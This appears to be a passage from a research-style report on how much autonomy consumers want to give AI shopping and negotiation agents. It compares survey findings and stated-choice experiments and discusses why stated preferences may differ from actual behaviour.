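In all the polls, far more people want help with shopping than want an agent to do it alone. The share who would let an agent buy varies more from poll to poll because the questions differed. Being comfortable with agents that buy, for example, is a weaker commitment than being willing to let one decide. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026) reports that most consumers would let agents make purchases with the right guardrails, but this condition is easy to agree to because each respondent can imagine whatever guardrails would satisfy her.

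Survey results also depend on who is asked. Forkast compares Riskified's figure with one from the company's poll the previous quarter, in which 70% had at least some comfort with agents making purchases, and presents the difference as a drop. But the earlier poll covered 5,400 people in several markets around the world, and the later one covered only two countries, so opinion may not have changed at all.

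The category "travel" can cover different decisions. It came first in Wheeler and colleagues' survey but last in Accenture's ranking of what people would let an agent buy alone, at 7.0%. Only one of the five travel tasks in Wheeler and colleagues' survey involved booking anything, and the others included packing lists and restaurant suggestions. One of Accenture's interviewees, from Hong Kong, would let an agent handle plane tickets but wanted to choose the hotel room and airline seat themselves.

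Of the four polls, only Accenture's asked about negotiation. Its 74% figure covers people who would instruct an agent to do specific tasks "such as negotiating deals, resolving complaints, renewing subscriptions or reordering". It is not the share who would let an agent negotiate, because it could include people who would only let one reorder products.

In a second question, people said whether they would handle each stage of a purchase themselves (0 points), work with the agent (1), let it act once they had checked its decision (2), or leave it to the agent completely (3). Accenture divided the average by three to get a score between 0 and 1. Wright and colleagues report that people were most open to agents acting for them in "negotiation and deal finding" and after the purchase, and suggest that these stages take the most effort and involve the least emotion.

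No stage of shopping scored above about 0.54, equivalent to an average of 1.6 points out of 3. Even for the stages people were most willing to delegate, the average answer lay between working with the agent and checking its decisions. Negotiation ranks high among the stages people would delegate, but they still want a say in it. This seems consistent with the chip game, in which people preferred an adviser to a delegate.

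Groups that chose differently can also have the same average. Suppose five people out of ten would leave the negotiating entirely to an agent and five would not use one at all. Their score is 15 points out of a possible 30, or 0.5. Now suppose five would work with the agent and five would check its decisions. The score is again 0.5, but nobody in this second group would let the agent bargain alone, so a company designing one would need to know which group its users resembled.

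The stage also combines negotiation with deal finding, which may involve no bargaining, as when an agent looks for a discount code. Not every negotiation is low in emotion either. That description fits buying a home much less well than a mobile phone contract, where it may be accurate. Accenture's respondents were indeed most willing to let agents buy recurring services such as insurance and utilities, at 12.5%.

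### Choosing between imaginary agents

Asking people whether they want control encourages them to say yes, because they don't have to give anything up for it. In a stated-choice experiment, they choose between options where more control comes with a higher price or a worse result. Researchers vary the options' features at random and use people's choices to estimate how much each feature matters to them.

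Suppose the tenant sees these two agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $10 a month | $5 a month |
| Usual reduction in rent | $40 a month | $55 a month |
| Autonomy | Needs her approval for every offer | Makes offers and signs without asking |

After the fee, A leaves her $30 better off each month and B leaves her $50 better off. If she picks A, approving every offer must be worth at least $20 a month to her, after subtracting the bother of doing it. If she picks B, it is worth at most $20. One pair therefore gives only an upper or lower limit on that value, but many pairs with different fees and reductions can narrow the range.

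With answers from many people, researchers can give each feature a weight. Suppose every dollar after the fee adds 0.05 to an agent's score and the right to approve offers adds 1. Approval is then worth 1 / 0.05 = $20 a month. Agent A scores 0.05 × 30 + 1 = 2.5, and agent B scores 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so people should divide evenly between them. In the usual model, the share who choose A is

*1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))*

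If B's reduction rises to $75, its score becomes 3.5 and the share choosing A falls to 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. The other 73% would give up their right of approval for the extra money.

Unlike Wheeler and colleagues' survey, this method lets the researchers say that a feature caused the difference in choices, because it combines features at random and people who trust AI are as likely to see one combination as another. The researchers could also add a third agent that bargains alone but lets the tenant refuse the finished lease. That would distinguish people who want to shape every offer from people who only want to stop mistakes, which the survey after the chip game could not do.

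*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments on investing and dating, with 841 people in total. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income in the stock market with the help of either a human expert or an algorithm. Each adviser offered an estimated profit of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or made it automatically. Each person saw one of the 16 possible pairings of expert and algorithm.

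In one pair, the human expert gave advice that earned a 3% profit, while the algorithm made the decision itself and earned 21%. On £1,000, keeping the final say would cost £180. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely the expert") to 7 ("definitely the algorithm"). The average across all the pairs was 3.75, too close to the midpoint of 4 to show a preference for either. Across the three experiments, both control and benefits affected people's choices, but their weights differed between decisions about money and decisions about romance.

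The gap between 3% and 21% is too wide to put a precise price on control. Someone who picked the algorithm in that pair might still have paid £100 to keep the final say. Participants were also told that, in the version without control, the money would leave their bank account automatically. Some may have objected more to the automatic payment than to losing the decision, just as a tenant might let an agent choose her flat but not pay the deposit.

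*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) applies a related method to online shopping. For each of a series of scenarios, people choose how far an agent should go: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". The scenarios vary whether the evidence settles the buyer's main concern about the product, whether she can return it, how the price compares with her limit, and whether she has to hurry. The title refers to the difference between wanting a product and allowing an agent to buy it.

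All four factors apply to a lease, and they would often conflict. The tenant can't return it, which is a reason to confirm first, but another applicant may sign while she is thinking. Bargaining adds a difficulty absent from both studies, because the rent reduction in the pair above depends on how the landlord reacts to each agent. If respondents realise this, they will not accept the stated figures as given, and the estimated value of approval will include their guesses about the landlord.

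### When answers and behaviour part ways

People do not always do what they say they prefer, as the chip game showed. Schaap and colleagues cite a study by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used that advice.

Shao and colleagues compared workers' desire for automation with how people used Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations with the strongest desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude's use. The researchers see this as unmet demand and conclude that usage records can lag behind workers' needs. It could also mean that workers find it easier to say they want automation than to adopt it. The comparison does not show which explanation is right, because occupations differ in size and in access to AI, and using a chatbot to answer questions is different from letting an agent take over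 a task.

People can treat hypothetical questions about money loosely. When Wheeler and colleagues asked participants what they would pay for an automated version of each task, the median was $10 for a single use, but one answer was $200,000. Participants offered nothing in 28.8% of cases but refused automation altogether in only 16.0%, so some wanted help that they would not pay for.

It is hard to tell whether hypothetical answers overstate or understate how much control people would want. Approval takes no effort in a survey, so people may ask for more of it than they would use, and consent fatigue among phone users suggests that many would stop reading approval requests. But people may also ask for too little control because they cannot foresee what will bother them, as the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study found with the unreviewed email.

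Experience can also change what people want. In Accenture's poll, 31% said that trying agents on cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with letting agents buy alone. When respondents in the Blackbox poll were asked to imagine that an agent had booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date, 14% said they would stop using it, 55% said they would keep it for tasks that did not involve money, and 31% said they would carry on as before. These answers are predictions about something most respondents had only imagined, and people might be less forgiving if they lost real money.

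Surveys are more reliable for comparing tasks than for estimating how many people would allow an agent to act. If the same people answer the same question about a packing list and a therapy journal, most quirks of wording affect both answers, so the difference between them probably reflects a real difference in attitude. The share who would "let an agent negotiate" is more sensitive to wording, and can rise or fall if the question mentions approval, guardrails or price. Surveys can also reveal objections that records of use never show, such as the worry that life will be less fulfilling.

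Researchers could test more directly whether people's stated preferences match their behavior by asking tenants how much control they want, giving them a working agent with an adjustable approval setting, and recording the setting they are using after a month of dealing with landlords. They would also need to randomize the initial setting, because some tenants would never change it.
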